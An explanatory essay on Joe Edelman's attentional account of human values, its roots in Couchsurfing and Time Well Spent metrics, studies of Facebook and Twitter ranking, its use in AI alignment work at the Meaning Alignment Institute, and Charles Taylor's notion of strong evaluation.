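# Values as what people attend to when they choose: the attentional account of human values

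## What does it mean to define a value as something a person attends to?

The attentional account of human values is a theory of what it means for a person to have a value. Joe Edelman, who writes about the design of markets, software and other social systems, developed it, more recently with colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group. On this account, a value is a set of things a person looks out for when making a certain kind of choice, provided the person regards looking out for them as part of living well and not merely as a means to something else. The account draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Its main rival is the practice, common in economics and software design, of inferring what people care about from what they choose.

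Edelman gives the example of choosing tomorrow's breakfast at the supermarket. He narrows his options using four considerations. Money is short this month, so he looks at cost. He works better after a solid breakfast, so he looks at how filling each item is. He thinks about how he will feel afterwards, and whether the food will seem healthy in his body. He also thinks about taste, by which he means whether eating it might take him out of his morning routine and into a moment of simple appreciation.

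Cost, fillingness, taste and how the food makes him feel all steer his choice, but he counts only the last two as values. He would feel that his life was diminished if he never attended to taste or to how food made him feel, but not if he never attended to cost or fillingness again. He expects the objection that these are ordinary goals too, and that he is simply afraid of feeling ill or wants one good mouthful a day. He denies this, because noticing how he feels is part of how he means to eat. Another shopper, who sees thrift as part of living decently, could count cost as a value, and nothing in the breakfast example would show that to be a mistake.

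### How options come to mind

Economists use "revealed preference" to mean what an observer infers a person wants from that person's choices alone. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the idea in 1938, warned in the same paper that it did not address the problem of welfare, but people came to use it to judge welfare anyway. Edelman (2021), in an early draft, illustrates how much markets and democracies rely on it with two sayings, that the customer is always right and that the people have spoken. The product or policy with the most clicks, purchases or votes is assumed to serve people best.

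A couple of months later, Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, described the strengths of using choices as evidence of what people value before criticising the practice. Choices carry fine detail about how each person wants to live, and they show what people settle on, which may differ from what they say. People make choices in every area of life. Even those who are poor at introspection can buy things or vote, which leaves a record that others can check. But choices also reflect things other than what people care about. Sellers can misinform buyers, people buy things to keep up with the neighbours, and when nobody can get to work without a car, every car purchase looks like a wish for one. Yet a critic who sets choices aside in favour of "better" values seems to be telling others how to live. Edelman therefore keeps the premise that people know best about their own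 lives, and proposes collecting more information about how they came to choose as they did.

Edelman looks behind the recorded choice in two ways, one of which is to consider how the options came to mind. Suppose he says something witty among colleagues. When he speaks, at a time he labels t₁, he picks that remark over silence or his second-best quip, and an observer of revealed preference sees only this pick. But at an earlier time, t₀, he had decided to direct his attention to finding witty things to say, and had been trying out phrases in his head and looking for a funny angle on situations. The options at t₁ exist only because of what he attended to from t₀. Edelman thinks the earlier choice was much the bigger one and reveals more about him. That seems right, because a colleague who had been listening for signs that someone felt left out would have had quite different things to say at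 t₁.

At t₀, Edelman adopted an attentional policy. By a policy, he means something a person does regularly, or whenever a certain context arises, without weighing the pros and cons each time. *Two Things Oft Called Values*, a draft chapter of his online textbook *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, gives taking out the trash on Tuesdays as an example of an ordinary policy and looking for kind words when giving feedback as an example of an attentional one. An attentional policy applies only in certain contexts, and people who have one know which contexts those are. Edelman, for example, doesn't find vulnerability useful when he is giving directions to a stranger or when he is with his father.

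The idea has precedents in the study of choice. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, distinguished the alternatives objectively available to a chooser from the smaller set that the chooser "considers". The psychologist James Gibson held that animals directly perceive what their surroundings let them do, such as stand on a floor. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), in *The Origins of Options*, pointed out that research on decisions had focused on choice among given options and had barely studied where those options come from. For example, a diner entering a restaurant could tap-dance on a table or nap on the floor, but normally considers neither.

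In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) draw on this literature to describe a choice as a series of small decisions, each of which keeps or drops an option by some criterion. If choosing works this way, what people attend to as they choose is closely tied to their criteria, and asking them what they attended to is a way to find out which criteria they used.

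### Competition for attention

Edelman writes that he would like to choose words that are kind, honest, tactful, humble and inspiring, while staying calm, precise and passionate and moving with the grace of a dancer. Nobody can do all of this at once, because looking for the witty thing to say crowds out looking for the kind one. He infers that attentional policies are tested in use, much as purchases are. Following one policy means giving up others, so an observer can learn something about a person's priorities from the policies they actually use that a list of admired qualities would not show. The textbook chapter applies the point to being completely present and to endless compassion. Both sound meaningful, but people cannot keep attending to them in real situations, where much else needs their attention.

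However, attending to something shows only that it has priority in the person's circumstances, which can be bad. In the supermarket, the person attended to cost because money was tight that month.

A choice that goes against a value is also ambiguous, as Edelman stresses in an older essay on why values are hard to live by. People may forget the value when it applies, discover in trying to live by it that it rests on a mistake, or have a job or social circle that leaves no room for it. Someone who lies because they are threatened has not shown that they prefer dishonesty, but a strict revealed-preference account implies that they have, and that everyone in such a position is already acting on their true interests.

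These two ideas are in tension. If a value is something a person regularly attends to, then a value they seldom manage to attend to fits the definition badly. The more weight Edelman puts on competition between values as proof of priority, the less he can credit values that keep losing. He could answer that such a person has a policy of attending to the value but lacks the occasion to do so. That answer suits an employee whose job forbids candour, but it works less well for someone who keeps forgetting.

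### Parts and wholes

Competition alone would not distinguish cost from taste. Edelman separates them by also considering the kind of judgement that led a person to adopt a policy. He compares three cases. He watches the road while driving because he does not want to crash. He is careful with his speech at work because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. He decided to be more honest with friends after he opened up to one of them about a struggle and found that the friendship felt closer, that he knew more easily what to say, and that the friend was unexpectedly helpful.

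The person considers benefits in every case. On the road and in the office, he takes them as reasons to think the policy will bring about or prevent some result. Edelman calls this an instrumental judgement, and a policy based on it an instrumental attentional policy. With the friend, he takes the benefits as evidence that honesty is part of what a good friendship is, at least for him. This is a constitutive judgement, and a policy based on it is a constitutive attentional policy. To reach such a judgement, a person asks whether friendship without honesty would be impossible, or possible but poorer, or whether friendship has a kind of wholeness that appears only with honesty.

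The difference is clear when he has another way to get the same result. A taxi would get him home as well as driving himself, and he could stop watching the road. Flattery might win him a friend as surely as honesty would, but not the friendship he had in mind.

Edelman gives a similar example from his working life. He used to choose colleagues for their brilliance, their effectiveness and a shared sense of play. Then he noticed that he and one colleague were excited about taking part in the same long-term trends. This felt meaningful, and he began to look for that shared excitement first when putting teams together. His teams now seem more likely to stay together and have new kinds of conversation, but he says he would keep hiring this way even if he knew it would have neither effect.

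Edelman argues that people make constitutive judgements, rather than counting costs and benefits, because doing so saves thought. Someone who has decided that honesty and friendship belong together does not have to reopen the matter with every friend. This is nearly as true of instrumental policies, since no driver recalculates the case for watching the road, but constitutive judgements also leave the person with less to monitor. Either kind of judgement can be mistaken, but an instrumental one depends on a more or less complete account of costs, benefits and efficacy, and a change in any of them can undermine it. A constitutive judgement can rest on a few benefits that fit together well, and the person reconsiders it only on coming to suspect that the overall pattern was wrong.

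Edelman says that honesty is constitutive of good relationships "or at least naturally goes together with them", which treats a claim about parts and wholes as interchangeable with one about synergy. But going together with something is much weaker than being part of it, and synergy is usually causal. The textbook chapter was even less precise. In it he doubted that anyone could systematically separate instrumental from intrinsic values, and instead distinguished policies with one focused purpose from policies with diffuse benefits that nobody tracks. By that standard, going to bed early might count as a value because it helps in many small ways, even for someone who would give up sleep tomorrow if a pill did the same job. The idea of a constitutive judgement is an improvement because it can exclude that case, but only if we also ask a hypothetical question like the one in the hiring story,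 namely whether the person would keep the policy if the benefits went away.

### The definition in 2021 and in 2024

Klingefjord and colleagues build their version from a formula that they credit to Taylor, on which values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Their example is the choice of a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. The chooser wants a place that is open, and a place that allows the intimacy they value in connection. Both are criteria. Only intimacy connects the choice to something the chooser wants to uphold, honour or cherish, so only intimacy counts. Their definitions then run as follows:

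- An attentional policy is a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice.
- A constitutive attentional policy is an attentional policy that is not merely instrumental to the choice. The person considers attending to it to be part of living well.
- A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that often work together in a shared context of choice.
- A meaningful choice is a choice in which constitutive attentional policies play a major role.

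This differs slightly from the 2021 draft. A value is now a cluster of constitutive attentional policies, whereas in 2021 each policy was a value by itself. The 2021 policy was also something a person had adopted and applied regularly. Under the 2024 wording, a criterion that someone used only once could count as a policy, and the word "often" makes regularity a requirement only for the value.

The more important change is that the 2021 definition made a policy constitutive if it came from a certain kind of judgement, while the 2024 definition goes by the person's present view of it. A woman who grew up in a hospitable house may have always looked out for guests who seem ill at ease, without ever deciding anything about it, and she would say that a good life includes doing this. She has a constitutive attentional policy by the 2024 definition, but by the 2021 definition she has one only if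 she once made a judgement that she cannot remember making. The later definition fits her case better, and it also allows for mixed motives, because a criterion that is "not merely instrumental" can be both useful and cherished. But it leaves out the 2021 draft's explanation of how a person reasons from benefits to a conclusion about parts and wholes. Klingefjord and colleagues rely instead on what the chooser finds "intrinsically" beautiful, good or true, and they admit that these distinctions are a bit vague and that they will not defend them.

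The two texts differ less on meaningful choice, and the 2021 draft gives the fuller example. Janet takes a job at a company Edelman calls Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says it is the only way to feed her children and that she would feel crushing guilt if she refused. She also believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman asks which of these guided her search. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she should have found a wide variety of them. But if she was desperate for any job that would feed her children, she will have a narrower list of options, and her choice reflects her tough situation more than her values. In that case, she prefers a better situation, in which she could choose by her values.

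Edelman proposes that welfare calculations, recommender systems and methods of collective choice should count only meaningful choices, so that nobody gains by forcing people into a choice. But the length of Janet's list is a doubtful test of her values, since a woman guided entirely by responsibility would also have a short list in a town with one employer. Leaving out the choices of people under the most pressure is also somewhat uncomfortable. Edelman partly recognizes this, and suggests asking someone who makes a choice like Janet's whether she wishes her situation had been different, though he is not sure how to include the answer in the calculation.

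### Other things that people call values

This definition counts something as a value only if a person can attend to it while choosing, which excludes most of what people call "values". Klingefjord and colleagues asked people how a chatbot should reply to a Christian girl who writes that she is considering an abortion. One criterion participants arrived at was whether the reply encourages the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, which a person can attend to while choosing words. Someone might instead answer with a preference, such as for left-wing abortion policies, a rule, such as following the word of a religious leader, or an abstract word, such as "freedom". None of these yet specifies what to look for in a good reply.

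Abstract words fail to specify a value because they cover too many different things. Klingefjord and colleagues divide "honesty" into several values and write up each one as a short "values card". Three people who would all tick "honesty" on a form can attend to different things. One attends to doubts about the claim they are making, another to phrasings the listener could misread, and a third to bodily sensations of openness or constriction that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying.

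Preferences fail for a different reason, since they need not rest on values at all. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe that putting career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Economists have tried to repair revealed preference by leaving out choices driven by addiction or by correcting for bias. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to leave out requires a prior view of what is good for people. The attentional account also needs such a judgement, but leaves it to the person whose values are in question.

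A goal is an outcome that someone pursues. Edelman's older essay gives the example of a value, being sensual while biking, and notes that a rider could turn it into a goal by resolving to attend mainly to sensations on every ride this week. But a rider can have the value for years without making such a resolution.

The remaining use of the word "value", which causes most of the quarrels, is for a picture of how everyone, or some group, ought to live. Edelman calls this a social vision, and his examples include ideas of how a father should behave. The textbook chapter describes a man named Andrew who thinks that dishonesty is undermining democracy, so he denounces lies and sets an example of honesty wherever he goes. At that stage his honesty is instrumental, because it serves a purpose in the world. Later he finds that it has changed his friendships and his moods, and he continues for reasons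 of his own that have little to do with democracy. Edelman counts honesty among Andrew's values only at this later stage.

The definition also applies outside private life. Edelman thinks it captures what people mean by "the values of science". It includes intellectual humility when that is constitutive of doing science for a particular scientist, but excludes what a scientist does merely to get tenure or collect citations.

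### The costs

Edelman finds four advantages in revealed preference. He claims three of them for his alternative but gives up the fourth, which is that choices are simple to collect. Finding out someone's constitutive attentional policies requires that person to be more introspective and articulate, and the result is much harder for others to verify. He is not sure that these difficulties can be overcome. He hopes that interactive interviews might help people uncover their policies, that researchers might infer some policies from other data, and that visualisation and cryptography might let others audit the records. He says explicitly that he is not proposing his own interview questions as a way to gather data on the scale that welfare calculations need.

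It is harder to verify why a person attends to something than what they attend to, and the definition includes both. An observer who followed Edelman round the supermarket could eventually work out by watching him that he compares prices and reaches for the tastier of two boxes. But she would have to ask him to learn that he attends to price because money is tight this month and to taste because he thinks a good life includes it.

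## How did the idea move from technology design to AI?

Years before he defined what a value is, Edelman worked on a system that asked people whether they valued how they spent their time. Couchsurfing is a website that matches travellers with hosts who let them stay for free. The number of matches was one possible measure of its success, but a match can also lead to an awkward night. In a TED talk transcribed in Amara's *What does it mean to spend our time well?*, the designer Tristan Harris says the site's deeper goal was to create lasting, positive experiences and relationships between people who had never met. Harris doesn't say who devised the measure for this goal, but a speaker biography, RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman*, credits Edelman with developing Couchsurfing's "meaning-based" metrics.

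### Good hours

Harris explains a measure that Couchsurfing introduced in 2007 and called "net orchestrated conviviality". The site estimated how many hours a guest and host had shared from the number of days they had spent together, and asked both of them how positive the experience had been. It then took the positive hours and subtracted the time people had spent on the website, which it treated as a loss to their lives.

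Suppose two people spend four hours on the site arranging a visit, and the guest then stays for three days and spends about eight hours a day with her host, or 24 hours in total. If both enjoy the visit, it produces 20 good hours. If both are miserable, it produces none, and the four hours still count against the site. A company that measures itself this way does better when people leave its website sooner, whereas one that sells advertising usually wants them to stay.

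Harris says these hours would never have existed without Couchsurfing, but the total can't establish that, because the same traveller might have had an equally good evening with someone at a hostel. The question about enjoyment may not have filtered out much, since the organisation's own figures, printed in the student newspaper The Other Press (2010), rated 99.7% of reported experiences as positive. If the measure used the same reports, it was close to hours together minus hours online. It also didn't record what had made the hours good, so it contained nothing yet about values.

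Harris and Edelman then co-founded Time Well Spent, a nonprofit campaign that later became the Center for Humane Technology. The campaign was active by the time Harris gave his Stanford talk, *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (Harris, 2017). By then, the problem had become the design of everyday software. Harris compares checking a phone to playing a slot machine, and says he still falls for the trick even though, as a designer, he knows exactly how it works. He therefore wants companies to change what they measure. A social network for people who like cooking could count the cooking nights it led to and the articles readers were glad to have read, then subtract the scrolling they regretted.

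Accounts differ on who coined the campaign's name, Time Well Spent. RadicalxChange credits Edelman, while the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions* credits Harris. Edelman's profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes Time Well Spent as a family of survey-based metrics that led directly to changes in how Facebook's News Feed and Apple's App Store ranked items. This claim does not come from either company.

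### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave his product managers a new goal. Until then they had tried to show users relevant content, and now they were to get friends and relatives to interact more. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, and Fortune (2018) reported that time spent had fallen by roughly 5%. The Institute for New Economic Thinking describes this as Zuckerberg embracing "time well spent".

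*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show how Facebook defined a meaningful interaction. A like earned one point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The scale, as reported, does not distinguish a comment that consoles someone from one that insults them. The documents also gave a less publicised motive for the change, a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017.

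Later that year Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed post, about things white people are guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's own researchers were hearing the same complaint from political parties. One Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but when Facebook surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

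By 2020 Facebook was protecting the score. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. According to a memo by the employee who briefed him, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it meant "a material tradeoff" with the score. Facebook replied to Hagey and Horwitz that partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media, and that people will exploit any optimisation.

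For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, outside researchers Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and analysed posts from a sample of those pages between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the political share of posts was 15.5% higher in the first year after the 2018 change than it would have been without it, and 22.1% higher by the fourth. (These are relative increases, so a share of 18% would become about 21% in the first year.) The number of political posts hardly changed, so the share rose because there were fewer non-political posts. Zaman and colleagues think the ranking filtered them out. But their data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook displayed, so another explanation is that publishers stopped publishing posts that no longer reached anyone.

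Shaw, in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, studied American data from 2017 to 2019 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, supplied. The update showed users more of what like-minded people shared, a pattern that network researchers call homophily. Shaw estimates that for every 1% rise in homophily, unreliable articles' lead in engagement over reliable ones grew by 0.41%. This method attributes the effect to homophily, but the update also rewarded comments and reshares, which could have helped unreliable articles directly. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, report that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to Democratic ones. They are more cautious about the cause, saying only that it "seems possible" that the ranking was responsible. Meta called their findings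 implausible.

Facebook added up people's behaviour and called the total meaningful, so none of this counts directly against Edelman's approach. The surveys came closer to asking people what they thought of their time, and many of the answers were unfavourable. Still, political parties and publishers worked out what Facebook's formula rewarded and supplied more of it. They would presumably try the same with a formula based on people's values, which is a problem for anyone hoping to fix a platform with a better metric.

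### Engagement against stated preferences

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, they should often say they don't want what an engagement-based ranking picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

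Overall, people rated the tweets in Twitter's ranking slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread). But they rated the political tweets in Twitter's ranking lower, by 0.18. Tweets in the ranking also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed. So for political tweets, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted. For tweets as a whole, however, the experiment gives little support to the idea that ranking by engagement shows people things they would rather not see.

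Milli and colleagues then used people's answers to simulate a feed, choosing the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of the twenty or so collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the tweets collected, and a larger pool might have given a different result because it could have included more civil tweets from opponents.

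Even with a larger pool, their question could not reveal anyone's values in Edelman's sense. A reader who wants more tweets like one that mocks the other party might be trying to understand a dispute, or she might enjoy the mockery. To find out which, someone would have to ask what she was looking out for as she read.

### From products to language models

Edelman had been teaching designers to ask that kind of question for some years. He founded Human Systems, a mentorship and research network for redesigning social systems around meaningful lives. In *Joe Edelman on the Power of Values*, an episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he imagined a News Feed where anyone who posted a news link would be interviewed about why they cared. Someone who shared a story about help for coal miners might turn out to value the relationships that small towns make possible, and the site would display that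 value prominently above the link.

In his early draft, Edelman (2021) describes a similar exercise at his School for Social Design. Students ask people what they find it meaningful to attend to in various contexts, and discard answers that serve only some narrow purpose. They then ask whether a product makes room for what remains, instead of whether people use it. Edelman wanted to discount bad choices and also to capture wishes that individual choices miss. One of his examples is Alex, who would like to move to another city, but only if his friends move too. Because they each decide separately, they all appear to prefer the city they are in. Edelman's evidence that the method works is his "limited experience" that designers make new and beautiful things when they know what users attend to. He gives no measurements. His textbook, *Values-Based Data Science & Design*, belongs to the same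 period of teaching.

The idea moved to AI in 2023, when companies were shaping language models with people's ratings of their answers or with a "constitution", a written list of principles. In August, Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord proposed an alternative, Democratic Fine-Tuning, on the Meaning Alignment Institute's blog, and OpenAI gave them a grant to build a process for collecting people's values. Edelman describes the process in a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024). American participants, half Republicans and half Democrats, considered how ChatGPT should answer in a difficult situation, such as when a stressed parent wants to discipline a child. A chatbot helped each of them put a value into words on a card.

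They measured agreement about wisdom. Participants judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser, and the institute mapped these judgements in what it calls a moral graph. Edelman reports that many participants found values they considered wiser than the ones they had started with. These participants were judging what a machine should attend to when it talks to somebody else, whereas Couchsurfing members had judged their own time. Edelman, Klingefjord and Ryan Lowe turned the process into a general method in their 2024 paper and gave the definition of a value its later form.

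### The case against preferences and plain text

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues extended the project from AI models to the institutions around them. They argue that a model can do exactly what its operator intends and still do harm if the operator is pursuing the wrong thing. Their main example is a person's wish for connection, which becomes engagement in a recommender system, daily active users in the company's reports, and quarterly revenue in the market. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, which announced the programme, describes the same pattern in healthcare, where a patient's hope of being well turns into billable procedures.

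The researchers blame this partly on how engineers and economists represent values. A preference ordering ranks outcomes but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. It cannot easily show that one person cares about honesty because it makes trust possible, or that another looks after her health to be there for her children. When two groups disagree about free speech, their orderings show opposite rankings, as if the groups differed in taste, and leave out the arguments that might bring them closer. The rejection of slavery likewise appears as a change in what people happened to prefer. Edelman and colleagues add that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so a researcher who wants to learn someone's values from preferences must already have some idea of what values are to know which comparisons to ask about.

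They object to free text because it places no limits on what people can write. Suppose a company tells its model to "be helpful", and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving answers. The instruction doesn't settle which of these is helpful, and adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may have unforeseeable effects. People also contribute slogans such as "Family Values", which can express a considered position or just show which political camp someone belongs to.

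Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and specify how values relate to one another, much as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what anyone says. The attentional account is one of their examples. It excludes slogans, but a values card is also text, and a model told to attend to whether the student is coming to understand the material still needs a way to determine what counts as understanding. The researchers exempt law from their criticism of text because it comes with precedents and procedures for interpretation. That suggests the problem is mostly the lack of an agreed way to interpret text, and cards would need one too.

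The paper's introduction describes thick models as "already being used" in alignment and in the design of institutions, but a table of their drawbacks lists them as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The second description seems more accurate, as the examples are largely research projects. The field is also small, with about five full-time staff according to Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, an outside overview of safety research.

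The 2026 evidence supports the researchers' account of the problem more than their solution. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, which risks reducing complex, culturally rooted ideas to choices between two options. The review is not wholly independent of the 2025 paper, because it builds on an earlier critique of preferences by Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of that paper's lead contributors.

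Ahmed and colleagues also worry that researchers are replacing human judges with synthetic data and models that grade other models, which could leave people fewer ways to contest the values a system acts on. The Meaning Alignment Institute's work is open to the same concern. After the OpenAI project, Klingefjord's *Wise AI* raised $5,550 to fine-tune an open model, and the next step in the plan was to generate synthetic data.

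## What is Charles Taylor's strong evaluation?

"Strong evaluation" is the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's term for how people judge some of their desires to be higher or lower, noble or base, and not only stronger or weaker. Klingefjord and colleagues credit their starting formula to him. Taylor introduced the term in *Responsibility for Self* (1976) and kept it in a revised version of the essay, *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), which asks what people attribute to themselves that they would not attribute to animals.

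### Weighing desires and judging them

Taylor begins with Harry Frankfurt's idea that although animals have desires, and some seem to deliberate, only people have desires about their desires. Frankfurt called these second-order desires. Many addicts, for example, wish they were free of their craving. Frankfurt also imagines an addict who is delighted with his craving and would take steps to renew it if it began to fade.

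Taylor accepts this but distinguishes two ways of evaluating a desire. Suppose two addicts both want to be rid of their craving. One would rather spend his drug money on travel, and the other thinks the craving degrades him. Both have a second-order desire, but only the second is making a strong evaluation.

Taylor's example of weak evaluation is a hungry person who puts off lunch so that he can both swim and eat. His only reason not to eat now is that it would get in the way of something else he wants. Taylor calls a person who evaluates only in this way a "simple weigher". He still reflects, since he steps back from his hunger, works out the consequences and acts on the result. But for him, desiring something is enough to make it good.

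To illustrate strong evaluation, Taylor describes being tempted to do something cowardly. He refuses because the act is base, even though giving in would not take time or energy he needs for anything else. Here "good" means more than "desired", and a person can reject a desire even when it competes with no other. The distinctions Taylor lists include not only virtue and vice but also more and less fulfilling, profound and superficial, and fragmented and integrated.

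Taylor grants that the tempted man's desires conflict, because he wants to run away and also wants to be courageous, but says that this conflict is of a different kind from the one between lunch and swimming. Lunch and swimming conflict only because of circumstances, and a pool with longer opening hours would solve the problem. No change of circumstances would let someone give in to cowardly impulses and still lead a courageous life, because withstanding them is part of such a life.

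Taylor explains this by how the words get their meaning. Nobody can know what courage is without knowing what cowardice is, just as nobody can have the idea of red without other colours to contrast it with. A new word can also change the meaning of the old ones. The pleasures of eating and swimming don't depend on each other in this way, since a child can enjoy food for years before ever swimming.

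The dependence can be one-way. To understand honour, people have to know that people want to avoid death, pain and embarrassment, because honour is partly a stance towards these, but they can understand wanting to stay alive without any idea of honour. So the coward can truthfully describe his choice as one between living and dying, without mentioning cowardice. Taylor thinks this description is a cop-out because it omits what is desirable about the option the coward turned down.

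### Putting an evaluation into words

Taylor also describes a man who can't stop eating cream cake. At first the man sees his struggle as one between dignity and degradation, and wants to be the kind of person whose appetites respond to his higher aspirations. Then a friend persuades him that he has only been miscounting his satisfactions, and that cake isn't worth it because it raises his cholesterol, makes him fat and spoils other pleasures. The friend might add that the man's sense of degradation is left over from a childhood fear of punishment.

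Taylor does not claim to settle who is right, but he suggests that even the most hard-bitten utilitarians, who would side with the friend, may admire a life of clear-sighted calculation as higher than one of self-indulgent illusion. This is a good reply to a utilitarian who does admire such a life, but one who merely finds that it brings more satisfaction is not contradicting utilitarianism.

If the man accepts his friend's account, he may go on refusing cake, but his wish to control himself will have changed from a wish for self-respect to a wish for health. Describing one's motives can change them, whereas describing a table as brown leaves the table as it was. Taylor calls strong evaluations "articulations", attempts to put into words a sense of what matters that is at first confused or half-formed. An articulation partly shapes that sense but can still be more or less faithful to it,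 so the man could be deceiving himself under either description.

Abbey (2004), in *Charles Taylor*, gives the everyday example of looking for the right word for an emotion. Several words might convey roughly what happened, but one fits better, and finding it can change how the speaker understands herself. She may find an even better word later.

An articulation must be faithful to something that changes along with it, which makes it hard to say why one articulation is more faithful than another. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor leaves the notion of articulation "woefully under-articulated", and on this question the complaint seems fair. Taylor describes how people should proceed but doesn't give them a test. Someone who wonders whether it is honest to smuggle a radio through customs takes the word "honest" for granted. In what Taylor calls radical re-evaluation,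 a person questions the basic terms themselves, so she has no fixed yardstick. She has to look again, with "a stance of attention", at what her words were meant to capture, and be ready for quite different ones. Taylor compares this to working on a philosophical problem, where people may end up answering a question that nobody could have formulated at the start. He therefore thinks people are responsible for their evaluations because they can always look again, and not, as Sartre held, because they chose them without reasons.

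### Identity and moral learning

In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor uses strong evaluation to explain what it is to have an identity. He defines strong evaluations there as distinctions of better and worse that "are not rendered valid by our own desires, inclinations, or choices" (quoted in Meijer, *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, 2018). Taylor argues that people know who they are by knowing where they stand in relation to these distinctions. People in an identity crisis no longer know what is worth doing, though they usually still remember the facts about themselves.

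In *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity*, Laitinen suggests that Taylor's discussions contain two notions of identity. One is a person's "practical identity", her orientation in life, which consists entirely of her strong evaluations. The other is her self-definition, which includes much more, such as her habits, body, reputation and how far she lives up to her goals. Strong evaluations affect her self-definition too, because she uses them to decide which of her features to regard as really hers. A man who values courage and thinks he is courageous may accept some of his aggressive impulses as his own, while another man disowns the same impulses.

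Most people recognise several goods, and Chernilo, in *Strong Evaluations*, stresses that Taylor does not think one of them must always outrank the rest. This makes it harder to say how people could improve their evaluations, since they have no highest principle to check them against. Taylor's answer in *Sources of the Self* is that practical reasoning compares one position with another. If a change of view removed a confusion or took account of something a person had overlooked, she can have good reason to think her new view is better than her old one. She does not have to show that it is the best possible. Taylor calls such a change an "epistemic gain". In one of his examples, someone has misunderstood how love relates to resentment. Suppose a man doubts that he loves a woman because he often resents her, until he realises that people can resent those they love. He can know that his new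 view of himself is an improvement without having a theory of love, because he can identify his mistake.

But a recruit to a sect may also say that she has finally noticed what she used to ignore. Taylor can reply that she too is comparing her new view with her old one, so others can dispute her claim by pointing to what the new view makes her overlook, such as the friends she has dropped. This gives the two sides something definite to argue about, though it doesn't guarantee that either will recognise a gain when it happens.

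### Who is a strong evaluator?

Taylor holds that strong evaluation is essential to being a full human agent. The philosopher Owen Flanagan thinks it is optional, and that many decent people do very little of it. As Meijer reports, Flanagan points out that people scratch an itch or plan a holiday without ethical assessment, and that it would be moralistic to want them to do otherwise. He also argues that it doesn't help to widen the idea to include anyone who ranks her desires as better or worse, because a person convinced that her fashion sense or social class is superior would then count as a strong evaluator.

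The point about holidays is easy to answer, because Taylor never said that every choice involves strong evaluation. His examples of weak evaluation include choosing between a holiday in the north and one in the south. He can also accept that the snob evaluates strongly but with poor judgement. He allows that strong evaluations may be aesthetic, and in his 1976 essay he mentions a man preoccupied with how glamorous his life is, whom he considers shallow.

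Meijer responds to Flanagan's counterexample of decent people who are not strong evaluators by arguing that the weak evaluator is a hypothetical figure. On this reading, Taylor invented the figure to show what human life would lack without strong evaluation, not to describe a real psychological type. This is a reasonable reading of Taylor, but it makes his claim hard to test. A nurse might be patient with everyone and never have thought of patience as noble. If Taylor insists that she must be a strong evaluator because she is a normal adult, he rules out Flanagan's counterexample by definition.

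Taylor has a better reply in his later work. Meijer describes his argument that nobody who stopped caring about people drowning could shrug it off like a change of taste in ice cream. If the nurse would be ashamed, and not just surprised, to find that she no longer minded being brusque with frightened patients, then she already treats patience as something she ought to care about whether or not she feels like it.

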